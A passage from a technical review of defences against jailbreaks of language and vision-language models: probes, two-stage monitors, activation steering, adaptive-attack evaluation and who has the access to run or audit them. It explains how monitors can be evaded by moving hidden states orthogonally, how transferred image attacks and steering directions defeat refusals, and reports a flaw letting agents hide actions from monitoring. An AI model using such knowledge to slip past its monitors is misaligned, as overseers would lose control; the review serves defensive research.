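A guard model can also receive a written policy along with the request, which should let a company change the rules without retraining. Sadhu and colleagues tested whether detectors use such rules. Suppose a company has kept personal data for 400 days when the rule allows 90. If the rule is deleted or replaced with an unrelated one, the verdict should change, but it mostly didn't for any guard or probe in the study. One guard designed to take custom policies identified the right clause 91% to 95% of the time, but hardly changed its verdicts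 when the clause was swapped for a permissive one. Only models that reasoned step by step avoided this problem. That gives them an advantage when the rules matter, but they are slower, and running one on every request is expensive.

### A probe first, then a classifier

A two-stage monitor runs a low-compute probe on every request and a more compute-intensive classifier on only a few. Kramár and colleagues give the probe two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is at or below $\tau_1$ and flags it if the score is at or above $\tau_2$. A prompted Gemini model makes the final decision on prompts that score in between.

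Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. With fewer referrals, the combination could still beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. The improvement in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars overlap at most settings and the team drew the cost curves by trying different thresholds on the test data, but the saving is much clearer. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage cost more than using Flash and gave no better results at any budget.

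Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a similar system against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads every layer and scores the exchange continuously while Claude writes, so it can respond to a harmful answer as well as a harmful request. Continuous scoring makes training harder because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange often starts with harmless text, and ordinary training would teach the probe to treat that text as suspicious.

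The team's solution starts by averaging the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens to give a smoothed score $\bar{z}_t$ at each position. The training loss then gives position $t$ the weight

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight depends on the score. Positions with high scores dominate the loss. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the opening a low score without much penalty, provided that it reacts to the harmful part. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm costs it a lot.

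When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the exchange. Anthropic made this classifier by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The table compares it with the team's earlier systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

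| System | Computing cost relative to the first system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

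During a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. Anthropic estimates that the whole system increases computation by about 1%. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was also deploying probes to flag possible cyber misuse while Claude generates responses.

The reduction in compute is large, but the apparent gain in protection could be due to chance. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the two-classifier system's rate, they would have found one or two. The final system also refused slightly more production requests than the two-classifier system. When the team tested the probe alone, it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

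Combining the two stages helps most when they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers. This is good evidence that a probe adds information even when a developer already has a capable guard model.

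The same condition applies to false alarms. Suppose the probe on the imaginary service passes on 95 of the 100 harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones (about 50,000). The second classifier then catches 90 of the 95. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, it raises about 500 false alarms. But both stages might flag the same harmless requests, such as questions from nurses about overdoses. In the worst case, all 10,000 harmless requests that the classifier would wrongly flag are among the 50,000 it receives, so the first stage prevents no false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues measured correlations on jailbreak attempts, so their results don't show where between these extremes a real service would fall.

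Neither study gives separate results for images or sound, and developers don't seem to have published comparable production figures for either. The order of the stages could matter more for a VLM, because an attack that the probe scores as safe never reaches the second classifier. If OmniGuard came first and Llama Guard 3 Vision second, nearly all the base64 pictures would pass without reaching Llama Guard, which caught almost all of them when used alone. A developer could reduce this risk by sending some inputs, such as pictures that consist mainly of text, straight to Llama Guard. That would save less compute, especially on a service where many users upload documents and screenshots.

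## Does the protection survive new inputs and adaptive attackers?

Sending pictures of text straight to Llama Guard closes a known gap, but attackers look for gaps nobody has listed. Most published results come from fixed collections of attacks, so they are weak evidence about those gaps and can be misleading. For example, JPEG compression protected ImageBind well until Zhang and colleagues prepared altered images to withstand it.

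A low attack success rate on a benchmark therefore supports only a narrow claim, that the defence stops those particular attacks. Three further tests are harder to pass:

- In an unseen-attack test, researchers use a type of attack that played no part in building the defence.
- In a harmless-change test, they rephrase requests, compress images or add irrelevant material. The defence should still stop the harmful requests and let the harmless ones through.
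- In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence, or can try inputs against it, and adjusts.

A defence can do well in the unseen-attack and harmless-change tests but still fail an adaptive test, because only an adaptive attacker tries to beat that particular defence.

### Attacks the defence was not built from

JRS-Rem, which subtracts the part of an image's effect that points toward compliance, has done well against unseen attacks. Wei and colleagues estimated the compliance direction from HADES requests that state the harm in the text, then tested JRS-Rem on other attacks. The table shows attack success without and with JRS-Rem.

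| Attack | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL-Chat-19B |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored requests | 67.8% → 9.0% | 24.5% → 10.4% |
| Rotated requests | 63.7% → 9.2% | 27.7% → 9.4% |
| Requests in base64 | 68.4% → 9.6% | 30.6% → 11.8% |
| Shuffled text and images | 85.2% → 14.9% | 68.9% → 9.3% |
| HADES image perturbations | 76.1% → 11.3% | 31.4% → 7.6% |

The perturbations come from the same source as the direction, so they are the least demanding of the five. The direction doesn't seem to depend on HADES. On LLaVA, directions estimated from MM-SafetyBench or RedTeam2K gave attack success rates within 1.7 percentage points of those from the original direction on all three datasets.

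A direction estimated from one category of harm also worked on others, though less evenly. A direction estimated from requests about animal harm cut attack success on violence from 92.0% to 14.7%, but on financial harm only from 90.7% to 25.4%. An average over categories would hide that financial harm was the hardest category for every direction tested on it, including the one in the main experiments.

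All these attacks deliver a harmful request in a single message with a picture. Contrastive scoring also did well on unseen attacks of this kind, but it missed multi-turn attacks. Unseen attacks that resemble the training attacks are an easy test, so researchers should also include at least one with a different structure. JRS-Rem, for example, does nothing about jailbreaks written entirely in text, because it corrects only the effect of an image.

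### Changes that shouldn't matter

The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini missed nearly every attack when the harmful request was surrounded by ordinary code, even though the code doesn't change what the user is asking for.

Harmless changes can also cause false alarms. The detector JailGuard alters an input in several ways and flags it if the model's answers differ too much. When Hua and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it flagged 51.9% of harmless inputs. One reason was that JailGuard rotates images, and rotating some of the test photographs from the VizWiz dataset changed the model's answers.

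Probes may be especially vulnerable to changes in wording. Hua and colleagues cite work suggesting that probes can rely on superficial language patterns and trigger words. A probe that has learned to detect the word "bomb" might miss a harmful request that paraphrases it and flag a harmless question about bath bombs.

Steering has a similar weakness. A September 2026 study found that rephrasing requests or altering images raised the average harmful-response rate of steered VLMs from 7.43% to 18.36% across 18 settings.

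Researchers can run this test on almost any existing benchmark by making several versions of each input. Wei and colleagues have already added noise to harmful pictures to study how the undefended model reacts. Testing JRS-Rem on the same pictures would show whether its protection depends on image quality.

### One direction among thousands

There is a geometric reason to doubt that a simple defence will survive an adaptive attack. A linear monitor turns a hidden state $h$ into one score, $w \cdot h + b$. If a change to the input moves the hidden state by $u$, the score changes by

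$$s(h + u) - s(h) = w \cdot u$$

Moving a hidden state at right angles to $w$ does not change the monitor's score. A hidden state in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 numbers, so it can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score. Steering has the same limit. JRS-Rem subtracts only the part of an image's shift that lies along its direction $d$. It would therefore not correct a shift at right angles to $d$, even if that shift led the model to comply.

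Hua and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for more confidence. They prefer layers with a wide margin $\gamma$ between harmful and harmless examples, and cite a bound on the error of a linear classifier:

$$P[\text{error}] \le O\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\gamma^2\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the length of the longest hidden-state vector and $n$ is the number of training examples. They say this matters especially for unseen jailbreaks. But such bounds assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, and an attacker can choose inputs that don't. A wide margin can still help, because the attacker has to move the hidden state further to cross it, but it doesn't guarantee protection.

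The geometric argument doesn't establish whether the later layers can still write a harmful answer from a hidden state that the monitor accepts. In an invented example, each hidden state has two numbers, and the monitor flags any state whose first number is above 2. It flags a harmful request at (3, 5) but accepts a disguised version at (1, 5). If the later layers can write the harmful answer using only the second number, the monitor has failed. If writing that answer requires a first number above 2, the disguised request gets a refusal or a useless answer, so the attacker gains nothing.

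Defenders who rely on the second possibility assume that harmful behaviour has to use the features the monitor reads. Attackers can also change hidden states only through the image and text they input, and the states they can reach this way may be a small part of the space.

### Must a jailbreak use the features a monitor reads?

Wei and colleagues provide the best support for this counter-argument. Their interventions showed that movement along $d$ controls whether LLaVA refuses, and their other results suggest that ordinary jailbreaks have a lot in common. For each HADES request, they ranked five generated pictures by similarity to the text, and the more similar pictures produced both larger shifts along $d$ and more jailbreaks. They also estimated nine directions from three datasets and three kinds of picture. At layer 19, every pair had a cosine similarity above 0.7, while two random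 directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative.

These results show that ordinary jailbreaks of LLaVA tend to use $d$, but not that a jailbreak must use it, because the attacks tested weren't designed to avoid it. The control with random directions doesn't show this either. A random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular direction, so even if a dozen other directions also led to compliance, the control would almost certainly miss them.

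When JRS-Rem removed the component along $d$ from every input in which it was positive, 11.4% of HADES attacks on LLaVA still succeeded. These attacks may have worked through another direction, or LLaVA may answer the same requests even without an image.

The counter-argument is weaker for monitors than for steering. Wei and colleagues chose $d$ by comparing the model's behaviour, then moved hidden states along it to change that behaviour. A probe learns whatever separates its harmful examples from its harmless ones, whether or not the model uses that feature to write an answer. A December 2024 study found that the latent monitors it tested were consistently not robust, which is evidence that the counter-argument fails for monitors of that kind.

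To settle the question for a particular monitor, testers would have to search with increasing effort for inputs that it scores as harmless, and grade how useful the model's harmful answers to those inputs are. If the answers became useless as the scores fell, the monitor would be measuring something the model needs to produce harmful answers. If the answers stayed detailed, the geometric objection would be right for that monitor.

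As a second step, the developer could train a new probe on some of the attacks that got through and test it on the rest. If the probe detected them, the hidden states would still contain evidence of harm, and a broader monitor might catch such attacks. If it didn't, the developer would probably have to monitor something else, such as the model's answer.

### How strong were the adaptive tests?

Several teams have tried to break their own defences, or have published results from tests they describe as adaptive. The table also includes two tests from earlier sections for comparison.

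| Defence | Did the attacker adjust to it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression on ImageBind | Yes | Attack success rose from 5% to 88% |
| MirrorCheck with random encoders | Yes | Detected over 98% of altered images with at least seven encoders, on ten images |
| VAE purification | Yes | No attack succeeded within 3,000 steps |
| JRS-Rem | Yes | Attack success of at most 14.0%, against 12.0% for an unaware attacker |
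| Probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash | No, although the test set is called adaptive | Missed 42.46% of disguised requests |

One strength of the JRS-Rem test is that the attacker had full access to the defended model, the directions, the threshold and the correction rule. Wei and colleagues also prepared and scored each attack on the same 100 examples, which favours the attacker. Without the defence, 79.0% of the attacks succeeded.

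The attack's failure against JRS-Rem is weak evidence of robustness, because there is no sign that altering the pictures made requests more likely to succeed even against undefended LLaVA. With the full set of unaltered HADES pictures of the same kind, 84.9% of requests succeeded against that model, and the altered pictures did no better. Wei and colleagues give no rate for the same 100 pictures before alteration.

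The three versions of the defence-aware attack succeeded 14.0%, 6.0% and 12.0% of the time. An attacker who knows about a defence can fall back on the attack that ignores it, which succeeded 12.0% of the time. The 6.0% result therefore suggests that the search missed better attacks, although a difference of six examples could be due to chance. With only 100 examples, the 14.0% result is compatible with a true rate between about 8% and 22%. The test also covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of attack, in which a single alteration had to work on all 100 pictures.

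Akbarian and colleagues tested purification, which rebuilds an image before encoding it. They counted an attack as successful only if the image's similarity to the target text reached 0.8. Undefended attacks had fooled the classifier at an average similarity of 0.52, so this threshold could have excluded some successful attacks, but it probably didn't, because most attacks on the defended model ended far below 0.52.

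The main doubt is still whether a better or longer search would have succeeded. The paper also describes its attacker inconsistently. The attacker can optimise through the VAE in the test of how much effort an attack takes, but not in the setting described in the discussion of related work. Akbarian and colleagues note that MagNet, an earlier defence that detected and purified altered images, remained vulnerable to adaptive attackers with full access. Their defence may be stronger, but MagNet's weakness is a reason to test it against more than one attack and at more than one budget.

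The main evidence for contrastive scoring comes from tests on a held-out attack type, so it measures protection against unseen attacks. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could study the method and find ways round it.

### A probe that does well on known jailbreaks

Kramár and colleagues are the most candid about adaptive attackers, though their Gemini study covers only text prompts about cyber misuse. They write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and that researchers have recently argued that doing so is extremely challenging, if not impossible.

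Their results also show how a fixed benchmark can mislead. One test set applies known jailbreaks to harmful requests. In another, a language model disguised each request, and an automated check confirmed that the disguised version still led to a harmful answer.

| Classifier | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised requests missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.7% |
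| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 10.64% | 33.87% | 0.2% |
| Selected probe | 2.41% | 42.46% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe | 2.40% | 43.39% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 3.33% | 35.50% | 1.17% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring token only | 0.8% | 3.94% | 43.97% |

The selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than either large Gemini model, but it missed about twice as many disguised requests as Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version of the attention probe caught nearly all of the jailbreaks and disguised requests, but it raised far too many false alarms on long prompts for a public service.

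Kramár and colleagues call the disguised requests adaptive red teaming, but the language model wrote them in a single attempt, without feedback from the probe. An earlier, iterative version did not do significantly better. The 42% is therefore a result for an unseen attack, and someone who adjusted to the probe might do better. The result also counts against the idea that harmful behaviour must use what the monitor reads, at least for this probe, because the requests led to harmful answers while the probe scored them as safe.

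### Varied data, more layers and more defences

Defenders have three reasonable replies to these results.

One option is to build the defence from more varied inputs, which works for the kinds of input that the developer adds. Training the attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate on long-context attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, but its miss rate on disguised requests fell only from 43.39% to 35.50%. Contrastive scoring needed five to ten examples to start detecting multi-turn attacks, so a developer can respond quickly to a new attack, but only after finding it.

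Defenders can also read more of the model. The probe on Gemini reads one layer and only the user's input, and Kramár and colleagues list both as limits of their work. If probes read several layers, an attacker has to avoid an alarm at all of them and still get a useful answer. That is harder, but the probes still leave many directions unread.

Reading the output may help more, because a harmful answer has to contain the information the attacker wants. An attacker could ask for the answer in disguised form, but then the model has to disguise it correctly and the attacker has to decode it. Anthropic's two-stage system reads both the input and the output, and testers trying to beat it found only one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. This is stronger evidence than that from any adaptive test in the table, although it covers only text and doesn't show how much of the protection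 came from the probe.

The last reply is to use the monitor as one layer among several. Suppose a service ran both the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash on every request, and either could raise an alarm. On the disguised requests, the probe missed 42.46% and Flash missed 20.65%. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 8.8% would get past both. If the probe also missed every request that Flash missed, 20.65% would get through, the same as with Flash alone.

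There is some reason to expect probes and language models to make different mistakes. Kramár and colleagues cite a study in which probes defended better than language models against requests written in cipher. But running both on every request uses most of the compute that a two-stage monitor would save.

### What a published direction gives an attacker

Attackers as well as defenders can use a direction that separates refusals from jailbreaks. The experiment that best supports JRS-Rem also turned most of LLaVA's refusals into compliance by pushing hidden states the opposite way. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the direction could in principle help attackers design stronger attacks.

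Publishing a direction seems to add little danger from people who already run the open model, because anyone with enough control to change its hidden states could fine-tune away the refusals instead. Attackers who can only send inputs to somebody else's copy are a more serious concern, because a published direction might help them prepare attacks on their own copy first.

Keeping the direction secret wouldn't protect an open model for long, because anyone can estimate it from a small set of examples. Secrecy makes more sense for a company with private weights, which could publish its method and test results but withhold the exact direction and threshold. Its evaluation should still assume that an attacker will eventually learn both.

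Hua and colleagues argue that the benefits of publishing a defence outweigh the help it gives to attackers. They don't measure this, but the case for openness in this field is good. Other researchers could spot the sign error in CMRM only because Liu and colleagues had published the formula. Researchers can also check a claim of robustness only if they can attack the defence themselves.

### What a convincing evaluation would report

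A developer deciding whether to rely on one of these defences would need a report with at least the following:

- **Separate results for unseen attacks, harmless changes and adaptive attacks.** The false positive rate should come from the same threshold, and the harmless inputs should include altered and borderline ones.
- **What the attacker knew and could do.** This includes access to the weights, the monitor's scores or only the final answers, and the number of attempts.
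- **Proof that the attack works.** The report should give success rates for unaltered inputs and for the attack on the undefended model, using the same examples.
- **Results for several attacks and increasing budgets.** If success is still rising when the budget runs out, the test has stopped too early. The headline figure should be the best result any attacker achieved, including the one who ignored the defence.
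- **Enough examples, with an error range.** Even if none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%.
- **The quality of the answers.** Graders should separate useful harmful answers from garbled ones, both to score the attack fairly and to show whether evading the monitor makes the answer worse.
- **A test of the whole system by another team.** The testers should attack the monitor, any second classifier and the model's own refusals together, with the thresholds fixed beforehand and no rival method of their own to promote.

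## Who has the access these defences need?

Another team can test a monitor, a second classifier and the model's own refusals together only if someone gives it access to them. Most outsiders reach a commercial model through an API, a service that takes requests over the internet and returns answers. They can see that the system refused a request, but not which part caused the refusal.

The same restriction determines who can run these defences, because reading or changing hidden states requires the cooperation of whoever controls the model's computation.

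### What each party can read and change

| Party | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts its own model | Everything, including users' requests | Weights, hidden states, inputs and outputs |
| Company running open weights | Everything in its own copy | The same, if it has the data and hardware |
| Customer of an API | Its own inputs and the answers | The prompt and image before sending them, and the answer afterwards |
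| Outside safety vendor | Whatever the host or customer passes on | Nothing inside the model, unless the host allows it |
| Auditor or regulator | Anything from answers to full internals, depending on the agreement or the law | Usually nothing in the live service |
| Attacker using an API | The answers, and the encoder if it is public | Only the inputs |
| Attacker with open weights | Everything in their own copy | Everything in their own copy |

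Verma and colleagues write that OmniGuard needs access to the model's internal vectors and call it inapplicable to closed-source models. That limit applies to outsiders but not to the developer, and Google runs probes on Gemini, a closed model, because its engineers can read the hidden states. Wei and colleagues describe the limit more precisely, writing that JRS-Rem, CMRM and ShiftDC have to read and modify hidden states, so the model's provider and anyone running the model locally can use JRS-Rem.

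The developer also has better data. Kramár and colleagues trained and tested their probes on real requests from different Google products, after removing personal information. A vendor with access to the same hidden states but no real traffic would struggle to estimate how many ordinary requests its monitor would flag.

A company running open weights has the same technical control over its own copy. But if it pays a cloud provider to run the model and receives only answers, it has only an API customer's access, whatever the model's licence permits. Open weights also suit safety vendors. A vendor can train a probe on its own copy of the model and send the client the probe's weights in a small file, so the client's data never has to leave the client's own servers.

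Anyone who downloads an open model can delete the monitor or turn off the steering. These defences can protect a service from its users, but they can't stop someone from misusing a private copy.

### What an API customer can do instead

An API customer can still use defences that work on inputs and outputs, such as AdaShield's safety instructions or ECSO's captions. They could also purify an image before uploading it, or run a version of MirrorCheck using the customer's own image generator and encoder.

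Wei and colleagues' results give some idea of what customers lose without access to hidden states. The table shows attack success on HADES for the two models whose AdaShield results are missing from the section on steering.

| Model | Where the harm is | No defence | AdaShield | JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT4V-7B | Text, with a matching picture | 71.7% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | Picture only | 66.8% | 11.6% | 9.2% |
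| InternVL-Chat-19B | Text, with a matching picture | 31.7% | 14.5% | 6.1% |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | Picture only | 67.7% | 20.5% | 3.6% |

AdaShield provides much of the protection without any special access. Its main drawback on ShareGPT4V is that it makes ordinary answers worse. It lowered accuracy on ScienceQA from 62.7% to 39.6%, while JRS-Rem left it unchanged. On InternVL, AdaShield lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. These figures come from the paper that introduced JRS-Rem. A customer can test AdaShield on its own product in an afternoon, so it makes sense to do that before concluding that it needs access to hidden states.

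The customer could also run an open VLM alongside the closed one and train a probe on the open model's hidden states. But the probe then loses its cost advantage, and it may miss disguised text that only the closed product can read.

### The attacker's copy of the encoder

An attacker who uses a closed product can change only the inputs. However, Zhang and colleagues note that many systems, such as LLaVA, use an encoder that somebody else has trained, because training one is expensive.

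Suppose a company builds a closed product in the same way, keeping the projector, language model and monitor secret but using an encoder that anyone can download. The attacker then has white-box access to the encoder, meaning access to its weights and internal vectors, and the encoder is where the product starts to align images with text. They can prepare an altered image on their own computer, so the company doesn't see the failed attempts that might lead it to block their account.

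If the product uses a different encoder, the attacker can prepare the image on similar public encoders and hope that it also works on the product's. Zhang and colleagues prepared images on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and tested them on classifiers built on other encoders. The images fooled the ImageBind classifier in 100% of cases and the AudioCLIP classifier in 90%. ImageBind is an easy target for this attack because its developers started its image encoder from CLIP's weights.

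Researchers also attacked Titan, a commercial embedding model whose weights Amazon keeps private. Images prepared on public encoders and then refined by querying Titan succeeded in 42% of the examples in a classification test. This refinement is easier against an embedding service than against a chatbot, because the service returns a vector for every input, which the attacker can use to check whether the last change helped.

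These experiments date from 2023. They show that an attack can transfer to a closed product, but they don't measure how often it would succeed against products sold now. A current developer may have retrained a public encoder, trained a private one or built a model without an encoder. If the product has a language model and a monitor behind the encoder, an attacker who misleads the encoder must still get past both. A developer that reuses a public encoder can measure its exposure by using the public version to prepare altered images and submitting them to the finished product.

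### Three ways to let outsiders in

A host that wants outside help has three main options.

| Arrangement | What leaves the host | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The host runs the monitor and returns a score | One number per request | Outsiders have to trust that the monitor works as described |
| The host exports hidden states | Thousands of numbers per token | The vectors can reveal information about users and the model |
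| Outsiders work inside the host's systems | Reports the host has checked | The host controls what outsiders see and publish |

If the host returns a score, each customer can choose its own threshold. A children's education service could block anything mildly suspicious, while a security company could allow more. But an attacker can sign up as a customer and use the scores to learn which changes make an attack look harmless. The host could reduce this risk by returning only "flagged" or "not flagged", or by giving exact scores only to customers it has vetted.

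The host could also let a vendor upload its own probe and receive only the scores. This seems to keep the hidden states private, but it doesn't if the vendor can upload enough probes. The vendor knows each probe's weights, so every score is an equation about the hidden state $h$. If the rows of the matrix $W$ are the weights of as many independent probes as $h$ has numbers, then

$$s = Wh + b \quad \Rightarrow \quad h = W^{-1}(s - b)$$

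where $s$ holds the scores and $b$ the constants the vendor chose. With a hidden state of two numbers, a probe with weights (1, 0) might return 4 and a probe with weights (1, 1) might return 9. If both constants are zero, the hidden state must be (4, 5). For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the vendor would need 4,096 probes on the same input. A host that offers this service should therefore limit the number of probes and round the scores.

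Exporting hidden states gives outsiders the most freedom, since they can train any monitor they like, but it also gives away trade secrets. For example, anyone who receives a hidden state can find its length by counting the numbers in it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators could work out details such as this length from the probabilities a model gives to its next tokens.

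When outsiders work on site, the host can keep both its vectors and its users' data on its own computers. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on a company device that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two researchers could examine the code and documentation of the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, and they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

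That system isn't known to read hidden states, but the result is a good argument for inside access, because someone who could only send requests would probably have found such a flaw harder to find. The public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood published a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact, and they could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

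For everyday use, a monitor that the host runs seems the best choice, because it exposes the least information. Exporting hidden states is easier to justify for research on test images that contain no user data.

### What an exported vector reveals about a user

A single exported vector can reveal the subject of a private photograph, even though the vector looks meaningless to a person. BindDiffusion generates pictures from just one ImageBind vector per image. When the vectors came from unaltered images, a classifier recognised the right subject in 42% of the generated pictures.

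LLaVA's encoder outputs far more than that. It turns an image of 338,688 colour values (336 × 336 pixels in three colours) into 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or 589,824 numbers. The encoder may still discard detail, but the size of its output doesn't force it to. Anyone with the image vectors and a copy of LLaVA's projector and language model can recover the content without a special method, by asking the model to describe the photograph or read out the text in it.

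A host should therefore protect exported image vectors as carefully as the photographs they came from, and can reduce the risk by exporting only what a monitor needs. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the last token's hidden state at one layer takes up about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. The hidden states of 600 tokens at all 32 layers take up about 160 megabytes, which is also a lot to send for every request. The smaller export can still be sensitive, because the last hidden state can combine information from the whole input. Even a score can be sensitive if it shows that someone asked about an overdose.

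Charnock and colleagues discuss technical ways to give outsiders deeper access without exposing the underlying information. One is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where software can process data that the people running it can't see. The researchers expect that such tools will need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them at scale.

### Permission to change hidden states

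Write access to a model's internal representations is more dangerous than read access. A vendor allowed to add any vector could turn most of the model's refusals into compliance, as Wei and colleagues did with LLaVA. The vendor could do this for every user of a service, by mistake or on purpose.

The host can keep that power. The vendor would propose a direction and supply its test results, and the host would repeat the tests and apply the correction. The host could also decide in advance which layers the correction may change and how strong it may be. This is a little slower than letting the vendor update the correction directly, but the host would catch a reversed sign before it reached users.

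Deciding who is responsible for a mistake is harder. Suppose a hospital uses a VLM hosted by a cloud company, with a steering method from a safety vendor. The correction removes too much information from a photograph of a medicine label, and the model gives the wrong dose. The vendor may have supplied a bad direction, the cloud company may have implemented it incorrectly, as may have happened with CMRM, or the hospital may have asked for too high a strength. The answer looks normal, so nobody has a reason to check it at the time.

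The three organisations could at least make such a mistake traceable. For each corrected answer, the host would record the versions of the model and the direction, the layers and the strength, and it would be able to rerun the request without steering. If the dose is right without steering, the correction probably caused the mistake. The organisations should agree in their contract who pays in that case. A sensible default is for the host to be responsible for faults in how the correction runs, since no one else can inspect or stop it, and for the vendor to be responsible for the claims it made about the direction.

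A monitor's mistakes are easier to investigate, because the host can store its score and threshold.

### Fitting a defence into a working service

A probe takes almost no compute to run, but the software that serves the model has to pass it the right hidden states before discarding them. This is simple in a laboratory. Wei and colleagues ran their experiments on one graphics card, one request at a time. A busy service usually processes many requests together and may split a large model over several chips. A steering method then has to apply the right correction to each user's request without affecting the others.

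Services also save computation by storing the intermediate results for text that appears in many prompts, such as a company's standing instructions. They usually store what the attention layers need but not the hidden states. A probe that scores every token can't score the stored text without those states, so the service has to save the probe's results too.

Some of these problems have simple solutions. Kramár and colleagues note that an attention probe doesn't have to start again whenever the model processes a new token. Each part of its score is a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another, so the service can keep the two sums and add to them. Training on very long prompts was harder. The hidden states for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the chips' memory, so the team had to build a system that moved them in and out.

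Steering can require more computation. JRS-Rem processes the prompt two additional times to estimate the image's effect. Wei and colleagues call this negligible because generating a long answer, typically over 128 tokens, takes most of the computation. That is reasonable for a chatbot that writes several paragraphs, but a service that answers "yes" or "no" to questions about photographs spends most of its computation on the prompt, so JRS-Rem could more than double the total.

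The developer also has to maintain the defence when the model changes. Fine-tuning the model, replacing its encoder or storing its weights at lower precision could all change the hidden states, so the developer should repeat the safety and utility tests after each change. It is easy to test by mistake on requests that were also used to estimate a direction. Wei and colleagues avoided this by excluding every version of those requests from the evaluation, including versions with other pictures.

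Refitting can be quick once the developer has the right examples. On three kinds of text attack that hide a request in computer code, OmniGuard's accuracy started near 50%, about chance. Verma and colleagues raised it to nearly 100% with fewer than five examples of each. Evaluation takes longer, because measuring how often the updated probe will flag ordinary users requires more than a few examples.

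A company running open weights can delay an update until it finishes testing. A vendor whose probe runs on somebody else's closed model depends on the host to announce changes and keep the old version available while the vendor adjusts.

### What an auditor needs to see

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit requires. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more than the ability to send inputs and see outputs, known as black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access tests the system as it behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than stronger access.

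The two positions are compatible. Sending requests is the right way for a regulator to measure how often a service answers harmful ones. But these tests don't show whether the monitor works or the model would have refused anyway, which matters if a later update weakens the model's own refusals.

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels. The last column applies their levels to a monitor.

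| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to its requests | How often the whole service refuses harmful and harmless requests |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as hidden states or token probabilities | Whether another probe on the same hidden states would do better |
| White-box | Full internals, including the ability to compute gradients and fine-tune | How the monitor holds up against an attacker with full knowledge |

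An auditor also needs the monitor's scores and threshold, which a company might withhold even from someone who can read the hidden states. The auditor needs time to develop an attack, see it fail and try another, but according to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the European Union, the main text on this is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Providers can also show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, including by requesting access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

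The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues write that it doesn't specify what this means, although it refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative processes". They match these phrases to their three access levels, so on their reading black-box access could be appropriate for a minor update. An evaluator who wants hidden states therefore can't rely on this requirement to get them.

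### Do the embedded evaluators get hidden states?

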